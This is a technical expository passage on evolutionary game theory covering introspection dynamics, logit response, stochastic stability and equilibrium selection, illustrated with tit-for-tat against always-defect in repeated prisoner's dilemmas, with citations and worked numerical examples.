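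A small increase in sensitivity can raise the weaker equilibrium's share, because both equilibria gain share from the mismatches. At δ = 0.45, the loss is 0.35 for mutual TFT and 0.55 for defection, so defection is stronger. The share of mutual TFT still rises from 25% at β = 0 to about 29% at β = 2.3, then falls to 12% at β = 10. This rise and fall occurs whenever the weaker equilibrium's loss is more than a third of the stronger one's.

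Only the products βK and βL enter the formula. Doubling all the payoffs therefore has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the payoffs.

### Logit response and potential games

Economists had already studied a closely related rule, logit response. A revising player picks each available strategy with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where the payoff is what that strategy earns against the other players' current strategies. If the player has two strategies, the probability of picking the one not currently in use equals the switching probability under introspection dynamics. Couto and Pal (2023) prove that the two processes are identical whenever every player has two strategies, for any number of players.

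The weights also have a counterpart in physics, where a Gibbs distribution gives each state of a system a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, credit the economist Lawrence Blume with recognising that such distributions can be interpreted as resulting from logit choices. β corresponds to one over the temperature, and a quantity called the potential corresponds to negative energy.

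A game has a potential if, whenever one player switches strategy, a single function of all players' strategies changes by exactly that player's gain. For TFT against ALLD, this function equals K at mutual TFT, L at mutual ALLD and zero at both mismatches. For example, a player who leaves mutual TFT loses K, and the potential falls from K to zero. Couto and Pal prove that in any potential game, with any number of strategies, the long-run share of a state is proportional to exp(β × potential) under both introspection dynamics and logit response.

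The potential doesn't measure how well the players are doing. At δ = 0.4 it is 0.6 at mutual ALLD and only 0.2 at mutual TFT. Sensitive learners spend most of their time where the potential is highest, even if they would both be better off elsewhere.

### More than two strategies

The game with strategies TFT and ALLD no longer has a potential once the players can also choose ALLC. Suppose δ = 0.6, player 1 starts with ALLC and player 2 starts with ALLD. The players could then make these four changes.

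| Change | Gain to the player who switches |
|---|---|
| Player 1 switches from ALLC to TFT | 0.6 |
| Player 2 switches from ALLD to TFT | 0.8 |
| Player 1 switches from TFT to ALLC | 0 |
| Player 2 switches from TFT to ALLD | 1 |

The players are now back where they started, but their gains add up to 2.4. A potential would have to rise by 2.4 and also return to its original value, which is impossible. In general, the gains around this loop add up to δ(b + c), so the game has no potential at any positive δ.

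Introspection dynamics still has a unique stationary distribution in such a game, as long as β is finite. Finding it requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each combination of strategies, nine in this example. Deviation losses at the equilibria no longer determine the distribution on their own, because it also depends on the paths between equilibria. It now also depends on whether players use introspection or logit response, and in some coordination games the two rules favour different equilibria.

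Limiting each player to two of the strategies can restore the simple formula. *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-shot game in which players can cooperate, defect or opt out. If either player opts out, both get a fixed payoff. In one case, each player can only cooperate or opt out, and the benefit, cost and fixed payoff are 1.9, 1 and 0.25. Mutual cooperation then has a deviation loss of 0.65, and opting out together has a loss of zero. The paper's expression for the share of mutual cooperation simplifies to exp(0.65β)/(exp(0.65β) + 3), which is 39% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 10.

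Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater sensitivity, which they interpret as rationality, promotes cooperation. Here it does so because cooperation is the only strict equilibrium left when neither player can defect. Sensitivity also protects a player who cannot defect against someone who always does. At β = 1 the defector exploits this player 22% of the time and the player opts out otherwise, while at β = 10 exploitation almost disappears. With these payoffs, once β exceeds about 1.27, two players who cannot defect earn more from each other than an unconditional defector earns from one of them.

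### Who revises when

The exact formula also requires that only one player revise at a time. If both players instead revise in every step, each using logit response to the other's previous strategy, their strategies at any given moment are independent. At δ = 0.6 and β = 5, each player still uses TFT 87% of the time, but both use it at once only 75% of the time instead of 85%, and they are mismatched 23% of the time instead of 3%.

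In larger games, timing can affect which equilibrium learners favour. Logit response tends to end up at the highest potential when one player revises at a time and the game has an exact potential. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, describe this as a knife-edge result. They show that it fails for broader classes of games that have only an approximate counterpart of a potential, such as a function that ranks each player's best replies correctly but gets the sizes of the gains wrong.

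### Additive games

In an additive game, the gain from switching between two actions doesn't depend on what the other players do. The one-shot donation game is additive because a player who stops cooperating always saves c. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 is also additive. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) point out in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* that most prisoner's dilemmas are not additive. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector.

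Foster and colleagues extend introspection dynamics in two ways. Players can have different values of β, and a revising player sometimes mutates, which means adopting a random action regardless of payoffs. Let m be the probability of mutating to cooperation and n the probability of mutating to defection. In the donation game, a player with cost c and sensitivity β cooperates in the long run with probability

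(1 − m − n) / (1 + exp(βc)) + m.

A player who revises cooperates with this probability regardless of either player's current action. The players' actions are therefore independent in the long run, and the probability of any outcome is the product of the probabilities of each player's action.

Foster and colleagues give an example with b = 1 and β = 5, in which cooperation costs 0.6 for player 1 and 0.1 for player 2. Each player mutates to cooperation with probability 5% and to defection with probability 15%. Player 1 then cooperates 8.8% of the time and player 2 35.2%, so both cooperate only 3.1% of the time. Without mutation, player 1 would cooperate 4.7% of the time and player 2 37.8%. Mutation makes player 1 cooperate more, even though it produces defection three times as often as cooperation, because player 1 would rarely cooperate based on payoffs alone.

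Mutation and low sensitivity both add noise, but a player with a finite β makes mistakes with large payoff losses less often than mistakes with small ones, while a mutating player makes both equally often. If a player explores at rate ε and then picks each action half the time, m and n are both ε/2. This player still cooperates at least a fraction ε/2 of the time, however large β becomes.

The same method works for larger groups. In a public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a pool. Each player's contribution is multiplied by a fixed factor, and the pool is split equally among all players, so a player gains by contributing when their factor exceeds the number of players. In a three-player example with β = 2 and a 10% chance of mutating to each action, Foster and colleagues give the players factors of 1, 3 and 9, and the players contribute 27%, 50% and 90% of the time, respectively.

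The result for the third player depends on players considering their own alternatives. In any round of this game, players who contribute nothing earn more than those who contribute, even when contributing raises the contributor's own payoff. Someone who copies successful players will therefore tend to stop contributing. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, prove that learning only by comparison with other players puts an upper limit on cooperation, which introspection dynamics can exceed.

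The game between TFT and ALLD is additive only at δ = 0, when the future doesn't count. At any higher δ, TFT does relatively better if the other player uses it too. The sum K + L, which equals δ(b − c), measures how strongly each player's best choice depends on the other's, and is zero in an additive game.

### Players with different sensitivities

In games that aren't additive, the simple formula fails if the players' sensitivities, β₁ and β₂, differ. The four combinations of TFT and ALLD form a loop, with two paths between mutual TFT and mutual ALLD, each passing through one mismatched pair. Balancing the moves along one path requires the ratio of time at mutual ALLD to time at mutual TFT to be exp(β₂L − β₁K), while the other path requires exp(β₁L − β₂K). These agree only if β₁ equals β₂ or K + L is zero. Otherwise the process moves around the loop more often in one direction than in the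 other, and the stationary distribution takes a more complicated form.

Couto and colleagues use that more general distribution to ask whether more sensitive learners do better, and find that they do in a prisoner's dilemma example with β equal to 2 or 5. Players always prefer the higher sensitivity, and when the two differ, the more sensitive one defects more often and earns more. The donation game shows why, because a player's sensitivity there affects only their own rate of cooperation. Raising it therefore saves costs without changing what the other player does.

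A less sensitive learner can do better in a snowdrift game, in which each player's best reply is the opposite of what the other is doing. In Couto and colleagues' example, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets 0.1. The game has two strict equilibria, each with one player defecting, and each player prefers to be the defector. Two players with β = 2 spend 63% of their time at these equilibria, and two with β = 16 spend 91%. The next table gives the row player's average payoff for each pair of sensitivities.

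| | Against β = 2 | Against β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **β = 2** | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| **β = 16** | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Suppose the less sensitive player is cooperating while the other defects. Switching to defection would lower the less sensitive player's payoff only from 0.1 to 0, so with β = 2 this player switches 45% of the time when revising. Both players are then defecting. If the more sensitive player revises next, they switch to cooperation with probability 83%, which completes the move to the equilibrium the less sensitive player prefers. The reverse move is less likely because the less sensitive player would lose 0.5 by giving up the defector's role.

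Unequal sensitivity can also help players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With TFT against ALLD at δ = 0.4, the players spend 24% of the time in mutual TFT if both have β = 1 and 2% if both have β = 10. If one has β = 1 and the other β = 10, they spend 29% of the time there. The less sensitive player often tries TFT even when ALLD would earn more, and the more sensitive player quickly follows, since TFT is the best reply to TFT. The less sensitive player earns 0.66 on average. Raising that player's sensitivity to 10 would cut this to 0.04, because the pair would then hardly ever leave mutual defection.

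### When sensitivity evolves

Couto and colleagues then let β evolve. Members of a large population meet in pairs, learn through introspection dynamics and reproduce in proportion to their average payoffs. Offspring inherit their parent's β, occasionally with a small mutation. Learning is much faster than evolution, so a player's payoff in each pair is the long-run average given both players' values of β. When everyone has the same β, a mutant can spread if it earns more against the others than they earn against each other.

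In almost every game, β at first rises from zero, because some sensitivity is better than choosing at random. In most prisoner's dilemmas it keeps rising without limit, and average payoffs fall as players learn to defect more reliably. The exceptions are games where the gain from defecting against a cooperator is small compared with the loss from cooperating against a defector. In these games, one player's cooperation makes the other noticeably more likely to cooperate, so cooperating occasionally raises a player's own payoff.

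In the snowdrift example, β settles at 5.58, where neither a more sensitive nor a less sensitive mutant can spread. A more sensitive player would spend less time away from the two equilibria but more time at the one it likes less.

The third outcome occurs in a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both strict equilibria but both players prefer mutual cooperation. In Couto and colleagues' example, β rises to about 3.01, where more sensitive and less sensitive mutants can both spread. The population then splits into one group that chooses almost at random and another that nearly always picks the best reply. This process, called evolutionary branching, raises both individual and population payoffs. Among stag hunts, it occurs only when defection is the stronger equilibrium. If cooperation is stronger, greater sensitivity benefits everyone and β keeps rising.

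Couto and colleagues found that the choice between ALLD and TFT can produce all three outcomes, depending on δ. Their invasion test gives the following results for b = 3 and c = 1 if β starts at zero.

| δ | Loss at mutual TFT | Loss at mutual ALLD | What happens to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Rises without limit |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | Settles near 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Rises to about 1.3, then branches |
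| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Rises without limit |

Sensitivity therefore rises without limit both when players give the future little weight and when they give it a lot. Players end up defecting almost all the time at δ = 0.2 and cooperating almost all the time at δ = 0.6. At intermediate values of δ, selection among learners preserves some noise, and with it some cooperation that highly sensitive players would lose.

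Couto and colleagues found the same three outcomes in three-player public goods games. They also numerically tested four learning rules other than introspection dynamics: stochastic fictitious play, a payoff-informed rule and two kinds of reinforcement learning. The direction of evolution in a given game often differed between rules, but under every rule sensitivity settled at a finite value in some games. These were most commonly snowdrift games and stag hunts, where a less predictable learner can steer the other player towards the equilibrium the learner prefers.

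## Vanishing noise, stochastic stability and waiting times

In the two-player formula, the stronger equilibrium takes up almost all of the long-run time as β grows. The same happens in larger groups as the mistake rate ε goes to zero. Foster and Young (1990) proposed looking for the stochastically stable states, which survive in this limit, and Young, along with Mailath and colleagues, turned this idea into a method for groups that learn to coordinate. In many important games, only one equilibrium survives, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

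### Ten players choosing between TFT and ALLD

Suppose ten players choose between TFT and ALLD, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.6. At each step, one randomly chosen player revises their strategy. This player picks the strategy that earns more against the group's current mix with probability 1 − ε, and the other strategy with probability ε. (This is equivalent to exploring with probability 2ε and choosing each strategy with equal probability when exploring.) TFT earns more when over a third of the group uses it, which means at least four players if the mix includes the revising player.

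Without mistakes, the group ends up with everyone using TFT or everyone using ALLD, and stays there. To leave ALLD, four players have to switch by mistake. TFT is then the better reply, and the other six can follow without further mistakes. To leave TFT, seven players have to switch by mistake, because ALLD becomes the better reply only when three or fewer TFT players remain.

When ε is small, the chance of an escape is of order ε⁴ from ALLD and ε⁷ from TFT, so the ratio of time at all-TFT to time at all-ALLD is of order ε⁻³. The exact ratio is easy to find because the number of TFT players changes by at most one per revision. In the long run, moves between two neighbouring numbers must therefore be equally frequent in each direction, which gives the ratio of time spent at one number to time spent at the other. Multiplying these ratios from zero to ten TFT players gives ((1 − ε)/ε)³, which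 is 729 at ε = 0.1 and about 970,000 at ε = 0.01.

At δ = 0.4, TFT is the better reply only when more than three quarters of the group uses it. Leaving ALLD then takes eight mistakes and leaving TFT takes three, so ALLD is stochastically stable. In a large group with two strategies, the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave is the risk-dominant one.

### Trees

With more than two resting states, the number of mistakes needed to leave each one is not always enough, because the process may pass through some states on its way to others. The two-state chain shows what to calculate instead. The share of state 1 there is proportional to the probability of moving from state 2 to state 1. With three states, the share of state 1 is proportional to

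p₂₁p₃₁ + p₂₁p₃₂ + p₃₁p₂₃,

where p₂₁ is the probability of moving from state 2 to state 1 in one step, and so on. Each product corresponds to a tree into state 1, a set of arrows with exactly one leaving every other state, such that following the arrows always leads to state 1. The same rule, which goes back to Freidlin and Wentzell, holds for any number of states. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), which applies the method to learning algorithms, notes that it only requires the chain to be irreducible.

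A move that takes k mistakes has probability of order ε to the power k, so the product for a tree is of order ε to the power of the total number of mistakes along its arrows. As ε goes to zero, the tree with the fewest mistakes outweighs all the others, so the state with that tree is the stochastically stable one.

Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, give an example with three resting states. Two players earn 4 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If their choices differ, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 3. Of 100 players, 30 are risk-seeking and prefer A once at least 3 players choose it. The other 70 are risk-averse and prefer A only once at least 88 choose it. The group can settle on all A, all B, or a split in which the risk-seeking players choose A and the risk-averse players choose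 B.

| From | To | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|---|
| All B | Split | 3 |
| All A | Split | 13 |
| Split | All B | 28 |
| Split | All A | 58 |

The tree into the split that requires the fewest mistakes needs 3 + 13 = 16, compared with 13 + 28 = 41 for all-B and 3 + 58 = 61 for all-A. The split is therefore stochastically stable, even though its average payoff of 1.97 is lower than the payoff of 2 when everyone chooses B or 4 when everyone chooses A.

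There is a quicker way to find the answer in this case. Every tree has one arrow out of each state except its root, and the lowest-resistance arrows out of all-B, all-A and the split have resistances of 3, 13 and 28. Leaving out the arrow with the highest resistance gives a tree into the split, and no other tree can have a lower total resistance. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) uses tests of this kind for logit choice among many strategies, where finding the lowest-resistance tree directly is difficult.

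When several states tie for the tree with the fewest mistakes, counting mistakes identifies which states keep positive probability as ε goes to zero, but not how much time the process spends in each. Calculating the stationary distribution for smaller and smaller ε can mislead, because rounding errors can make the results appear to approach the wrong limit. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (Wicks and Greenwald, 2012) provides an exact algorithm. It repeatedly merges groups of states that the process moves between without mistakes, keeping track of each state's share, until only one state remains.

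### Radius and coradius

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability*, developed a simpler test for stochastic stability that also bounds the time learning takes to reach the stable equilibrium. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of states from which learning without mistakes leads to it. Its radius is the smallest number of mistakes needed to leave the basin, and its coradius is the smallest number that is enough to reach the basin from any state. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is stochastically stable, and the expected time to reach it is at most of order ε^(−coradius), where ε is the probability of a mistake.

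In the ten-player example, mutual TFT has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4. In the 100-player game, the split has a radius of 28 and a coradius of 13. In both cases the radius exceeds the coradius, which is sufficient but not necessary for stochastic stability.

Intermediate resting states can make the move from one convention to another much faster. Suppose the move takes ten mistakes. If nothing holds the group in place along the way, all ten have to happen close together, which at ε = 0.01 takes on the order of 10²⁰ revisions. If there is a resting state halfway, which takes five mistakes to reach and five to leave in either direction, the group can wait there for the second five, and the total time falls to the order of 10¹⁰. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate resting state from the number of mistakes the route requires. A halfway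 state that took only two mistakes to leave would help less, because the group would usually fall back before completing the move. *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003) extends the theorem to mistake rates that vary, in which case the most probable route matters, and it may not be the one with the fewest mistakes.

### When mistake rates vary

Counting mistakes gives a clear answer only if all mistake rates go to zero at the same speed. Bergin and Lipman (1996) proved in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that the method excludes almost nothing without this assumption. For any stationary distribution of the process without mistakes, such as one that puts all its weight on a particular strict equilibrium, there are small mistake rates, varying from state to state, that bring the long-run distribution as close to it as desired.

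In Bergin and Lipman's example, players earn 8 each at one equilibrium and 6 each at the other, but the second is risk-dominant, so it is selected when the mistake rate is the same in every state. They point out that players who already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment. They therefore set the mistake rate to ε to the power α in the basin of the better equilibrium and ε elsewhere. In large groups, these rates select the better equilibrium whenever α is above about 1.5.

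The same argument shows that cooperation can survive at δ = 0.4, even though leaving TFT takes only three mistakes and leaving ALLD takes eight. If players make mistakes at rate ε³ when TFT is the better reply and at rate ε otherwise, the probability of leaving TFT is of order ε⁹ and that of leaving ALLD is of order ε⁸, so TFT is stochastically stable.

Multiplying the mistake rate in some states by a constant does not affect which equilibrium is selected as the rate goes to zero, but it can greatly change the long-run distribution while the rate is positive. In the earlier example with δ = 0.6, if players make mistakes at a rate of 5% when TFT is the better reply and 0.5% when ALLD is, the ten players spend about half their time on each side of the tipping point. If the rate were 5% in every state, they would spend more than 99.9% of their time on the TFT side.

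Bergin and Lipman concluded that the theory needs a model of why mistakes happen. The main replies make mistakes depend on payoffs. *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2002) lets players choose how carefully to avoid mistakes, weighing the effort against the payoff they might lose. Players are then more careful in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which strengthens the original result. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result comes from players paying attention to what a mistake would lose them, and that it would hold even if being careful took no effort.

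Logit response also ties mistakes to payoffs, so the likelihood of a route depends on the sum of the payoff losses along it. With ten players and δ = 0.6, the four mistakes needed to leave ALLD lose 0.40, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.04, a total of 0.88. The seven needed to leave TFT lose a total of 3.08, so the ratio of time at all-TFT to time at all-ALLD is of order exp(2.2β) for large β. According to Norman, Blume found more generally that the known selection results hold for a large class of noise processes that satisfy a symmetry condition.

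These replies cover players who make fewer mistakes when mistakes would reduce their payoffs more, but not players who experiment because they are earning little, as players do in Bergin and Lipman's example. Under mutual ALLD everyone earns zero, so experiments of that kind would help cooperation. Researchers have tested in the laboratory which description fits people better.

### Attitudes to risk

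Even if mistakes are uniform, learners may not compare strategies by their average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let players value an uncertain payoff Z at

(1/θ) × log E[exp(θZ)],

where E is the average over possible opponents and θ describes the player's attitude to risk. A risk-averse player has a negative θ, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, and a risk-seeking player has a positive one. As θ approaches zero, the value approaches the average payoff.

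Suppose δ = 0.6 and half the group uses TFT while the other half uses ALLD. A TFT player earns 2 against TFT and −0.4 against ALLD, an average of 0.8. An ALLD player earns 1.2 against TFT and 0 against ALLD, an average of 0.6. A player with θ = −0.5 still chooses ALLD, because they value it at 0.51 and TFT at 0.46.

Mohammadi and colleagues consider games in which one equilibrium gives higher payoffs but the other equilibrium's strategy has the better worst case. They prove that there is a critical value of θ above which learners in large enough groups end up at the equilibrium with higher payoffs, and below which they end up at the safer one. TFT against ALLD is such a game whenever mutual TFT is a strict equilibrium, because TFT always risks losing something to a defector. Sufficiently risk-averse learners therefore defect in the long run, however close δ is to 1.

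The critical value also depends on the form of noise. At δ = 0.6, it is about −0.39 with uniform mistakes and −0.58 with logit choice, so learners with θ = −0.5 end up defecting under the first and cooperating under the second. In the ten-player group, the tipping point rises from 33% to 55% at θ = −0.5, so it takes six mistakes to leave ALLD but only five to leave TFT. With uniform mistakes, this makes TFT easier to leave. Under logit choice, the sizes of the perceived losses matter too. They add up to 1.45 on the way out of ALLD and 1.92 on the way out of TFT, so TFT is harder to leave even though it takes fewer mistakes.

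If an equilibrium has at least as high a payoff and at least as good a worst case, and is strictly better on one of the two, it is stochastically stable at every θ under both kinds of noise, again in large enough groups. Mohammadi and colleagues show that this also holds when two populations with different attitudes to risk play each other.

In the game with the split, all players would prefer that everyone choose A, so a planner might try to make some of them more risk-seeking. Mohammadi and colleagues find that this works only if the planner changes enough players and changes each of them enough. Moving from the split to all-A takes 58 mistakes, and each risk-averse player who becomes risk-seeking reduces that number by one. Moving back still takes 13, because that number depends only on the players who remain risk-averse. All-A therefore becomes stochastically stable once at least 76 of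 the 100 players are risk-seeking. With fewer, making the risk-seeking players more extreme does not help. Changing more players also cannot make up for too small a change in each, because even a group made up entirely of risk-neutral players would end up choosing B.

### How long selection takes

The next table is for the same ten players choosing between TFT and ALLD at δ = 0.6, with average payoffs and uniform mistakes. The last two columns give the expected number of revisions, starting from an equilibrium, until the other strategy becomes the better reply.

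| ε | Time at all-TFT relative to all-ALLD | Wait to leave ALLD | Wait to leave TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | 58 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 729 | 340 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 970,000 | 1.3 million | 1.2 trillion |

If ε = 0.01 and each player revises once a day, a group that starts with ALLD takes more than 350 years on average to reach the tipping point. An observer would almost certainly see only defection, although the stationary distribution puts nearly all its weight on cooperation.

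Waiting times grow exponentially with the number of mistakes needed, and in a well-mixed group that number grows in proportion to the group's size. With 100 players, leaving ALLD takes 34 mistakes instead of four. At ε = 0.1, the expected wait rises from 340 revisions to about 76 billion, or two million years at one revision per player per day.

The limit of vanishing noise is also a problem for large groups. Counting mistakes assumes that ε is so small that even one mistake in the group is unusual, but with 1,000 players and ε = 0.01, about ten players are making a mistake at any time. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* discusses a model in which two mistakes can move the whole population to the efficient strategy, so everyone uses it in the limit as noise goes to zero. At any fixed low noise level, however, only a small fraction of the population uses it if the population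 is large enough. *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games* finds the same kind of discrepancy when players interact only with their neighbours. The prediction for a large population can therefore depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the population size goes to infinity.

Short simulations can match the predicted selection without testing it. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang simulated two populations of 100 players that prefer different equilibria. When the first population was more risk-seeking, more runs ended near its preferred equilibrium, and the change occurred close to where the two equilibria are equally hard to escape. Each run lasted 1,500 revisions, with a mistake probability of about 0.000045, so fewer than one run in ten would contain a mistake. All runs started with each population evenly divided between the two actions. The simulations therefore show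 which equilibrium learners reach first from an even split, not how often they move between the equilibria.

### When convergence is fast

Ellison argued in 1993 that a long-run equilibrium is relevant only if players reach it reasonably quickly. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008) recounts that he compared two kinds of groups, one in which everyone interacts with everyone else and one arranged in a circle, in which players interact only with those nearby.

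Suppose the players choosing between TFT and ALLD at δ = 0.6 form a ring and each plays only with two neighbours. TFT is the better reply if at least one neighbour uses it. A single mistake can be enough to move the ring from ALLD to TFT. If a neighbour of the new TFT player revises before that player switches back, the neighbour also adopts TFT. The two then support each other, and TFT spreads outwards without further mistakes. At ε = 0.01, the first such pair forms after about 150 revisions on average. In a ring of 100 players, TFT then needs about 5,000 more revisions, or 50 per player, to take over. Leaving TFT takes 50 mistakes, because any two adjacent TFT players can sustain it, and separating them all requires every second player to defect.

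Local interaction therefore makes selection fast and decisive in this example. However, *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* finds that neither the number of neighbours nor the total number of links in a network determines the speed of convergence.

Kreindler and Young (2013) showed that convergence can also be fast in a well-mixed population if players' responses are noisy enough. Consider a very large group using logit response at δ = 0.6. If a share x of the group uses TFT, a revising player picks TFT with probability

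1 / (1 + exp(−β(1.2x − 0.4))).

When β is below about 7.8, this probability is higher than x until almost everyone cooperates. The share of TFT therefore keeps rising without the group having to wait for an unlikely coincidence of mistakes. With β = 5, a group that starts with ALLD reaches 90% TFT after about six revisions per player, however large it is. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016) study fast convergence in evolutionary models more generally, using Lyapunov functions, which track a process's progress towards a target.

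The form of noise affects how quickly play moves between equilibria as well as which equilibrium is selected. At β = 7.8, a player revising when everyone uses ALLD picks TFT about 4% of the time, and does so more often as the share of TFT rises, because the mistake reduces the player's payoff by less. Uniform mistakes don't become more common as TFT spreads. With uniform mistakes, the share of TFT settles near ε below the tipping point, so a large group would drift past that point only if ε were above a third.

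Less noise makes selection sharper but slower. With β = 5, the large group settles at about 98% TFT from any starting point. With β = 10, the cooperative state has 99.97% TFT, but a group that starts with ALLD gets stuck at about 2.4% TFT, and the expected time to escape grows exponentially with group size.

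## Cooperation when many repeated-game strategies compete

If players can choose only tit-for-tat (TFT) or always defect (ALLD) and are patient enough, mutual TFT is harder to leave than mutual ALLD. But if they can also always cooperate (ALLC), a player can switch from mutual TFT to ALLC without losing any payoff. Results for two strategies leave out this switch, which can change the strategy a population uses most of the time.

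### Neutral drift and indirect invasion

In a population of TFT players with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, an ALLC player earns 2 per round, like everyone else. Selection therefore neither helps nor hinders ALLC, and its share rises and falls by chance (neutral drift). An ALLD player earns 3 per round against ALLC but only 0.3 against TFT, so a lone defector does better than the others once more than 63% of them use ALLC. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, because ALLD cannot invade a TFT population on its own but can after a neutral mutant has spread.

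Defection can be invaded in the same way. Suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT) players defect in the first round and then copy the other player. Among ALLD players they always defect, so STFT can drift into an ALLD population. García and van Veelen add a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player. It loses 0.19 against ALLD but earns 1.7 against STFT, because its early cooperation leads to lasting cooperation. With the payoffs above, the new strategy spreads once STFT makes up about 10% of the population.

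*No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) proves that such weaknesses are unavoidable. If the future matters enough, for any pure strategy there is another that behaves identically when the two meet but does better against some third strategy. When occasional mutations keep the third strategy present, the one that does better against it can spread. For example, tit-for-two-tats players retaliate only after two defections in a row. They cooperate with TFT players throughout but earn 1.7 against STFT, while TFT players get caught in alternating retaliation and earn 0.89.

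García and van Veelen had shown earlier that, when δ is large enough, no equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma withstands every indirect invasion. To see how often such invasions happen, they simulated populations of finite-state automata, machines whose current state determines the next action and whose next state depends on what the other player does. Mutations could add, delete or alter states, and the number of states had no limit, so any automaton could eventually evolve from any other. With 512 or 1,024 players, δ = 0.75 and a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000, the populations kept moving between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies would not stop these cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutants arise and how often. Learners who follow payoff gradients instead of imitating others can also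 cycle.

If players occasionally make mistakes, every history occurs sometimes, so strategies that would otherwise earn the same payoff earn different ones. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) used this in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* to show that when mistakes are rare and players are very patient, an evolutionarily stable strategy of finite complexity must be efficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that players cooperate almost all the time. The result holds because mutants can use a mistake as a secret signal. In a population of defectors, a mutant defects like everyone else until a particular rare mistake occurs, then tries cooperating. If two mutants meet, they recognise each other and continue to cooperate. A mutant who gets no response goes back to defecting and has lost very little.

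Fudenberg and Maskin's test identifies strategies that a population would not abandon once everyone used them. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) passes the test for typical payoffs, and tit-for-tat (TFT) fails it. The test does not determine how often a population reaches that state, or how long it spends in other states.

### A chain of uniform populations

Long-run shares are hard to calculate directly when there are many strategies, because a population of 100 players with only three strategies already has 5,151 possible compositions. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, reduce the problem to one state per strategy. They assume that players copy strategies already in use, so a uniform population, in which everyone uses the same strategy, stays uniform until a mutation occurs. When mutations are rare enough, each mutant's strategy either disappears or takes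 over before the next mutant appears. The population is therefore uniform almost all the time.

The fixation probability of a mutant is the probability that its strategy takes over an otherwise uniform population if no further mutations occur. For a neutral mutant among N players, it is 1/N, because each player's strategy is equally likely to be the one that everyone eventually copies. Fudenberg and Imhof prove that, as mutations become rare, the long-run shares approach the stationary distribution of a Markov chain whose states are the uniform populations. The chain's probability of moving from "all use i" to "all use j" is the rate at which j-mutants appear times their fixation probability. McAvoy (2015) gives another proof in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* and extends the result to some processes in which not every state can be reached from every other.

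Suppose a population can only go from TFT to ALLC, from ALLC to ALLD and from ALLD back to TFT. In each period it leaves TFT with probability 0.02, ALLC with probability 0.5 and ALLD with probability 0.05. Visits to the three strategies then last 50, 2 and 20 periods on average, so a full cycle averages 72 periods.

| Population | Probability of leaving | Average stay | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
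| All TFT | 0.02 | 50 | 69% |
| All ALLC | 0.5 | 2 | 3% |
| All ALLD | 0.05 | 20 | 28% |

The population visits all three strategies equally often, so their shares of time depend only on how long each stay lasts. If the population could also move directly from TFT to ALLD, or from ALLC back to TFT, the tree formula for three states would give the shares.

In the ten-player example, leaving an equilibrium took several simultaneous mistakes, and one equilibrium had the entire long-run share in the limit. Under imitation, a single mutant can take over by luck even if its strategy initially earns less, so several uniform populations can keep positive shares as mutations become rare. Those shares depend on how often each kind of mutant appears. In the cycle above, halving the rate of ALLC mutants in a TFT population would double the average length of each stay at TFT and raise TFT's share to 82%.

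Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each of which is a strict equilibrium when everyone uses it. With equal mutation rates, a population of 10 spends 72% of its time in the long run at the first strategy, while a population of 50 spends 92% at the third. If players using the second strategy mutate a hundred times less often, that strategy's share rises from 6% to 87% in the population of 10 but stays below 1% in the population of 50.

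### Why the only strict equilibrium can get little time

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied ALLC, ALLD and TFT in finite populations with mutation and selection. Although mutual ALLD was the only strict equilibrium, the populations cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back, and the long-run average could be concentrated entirely on TFT.

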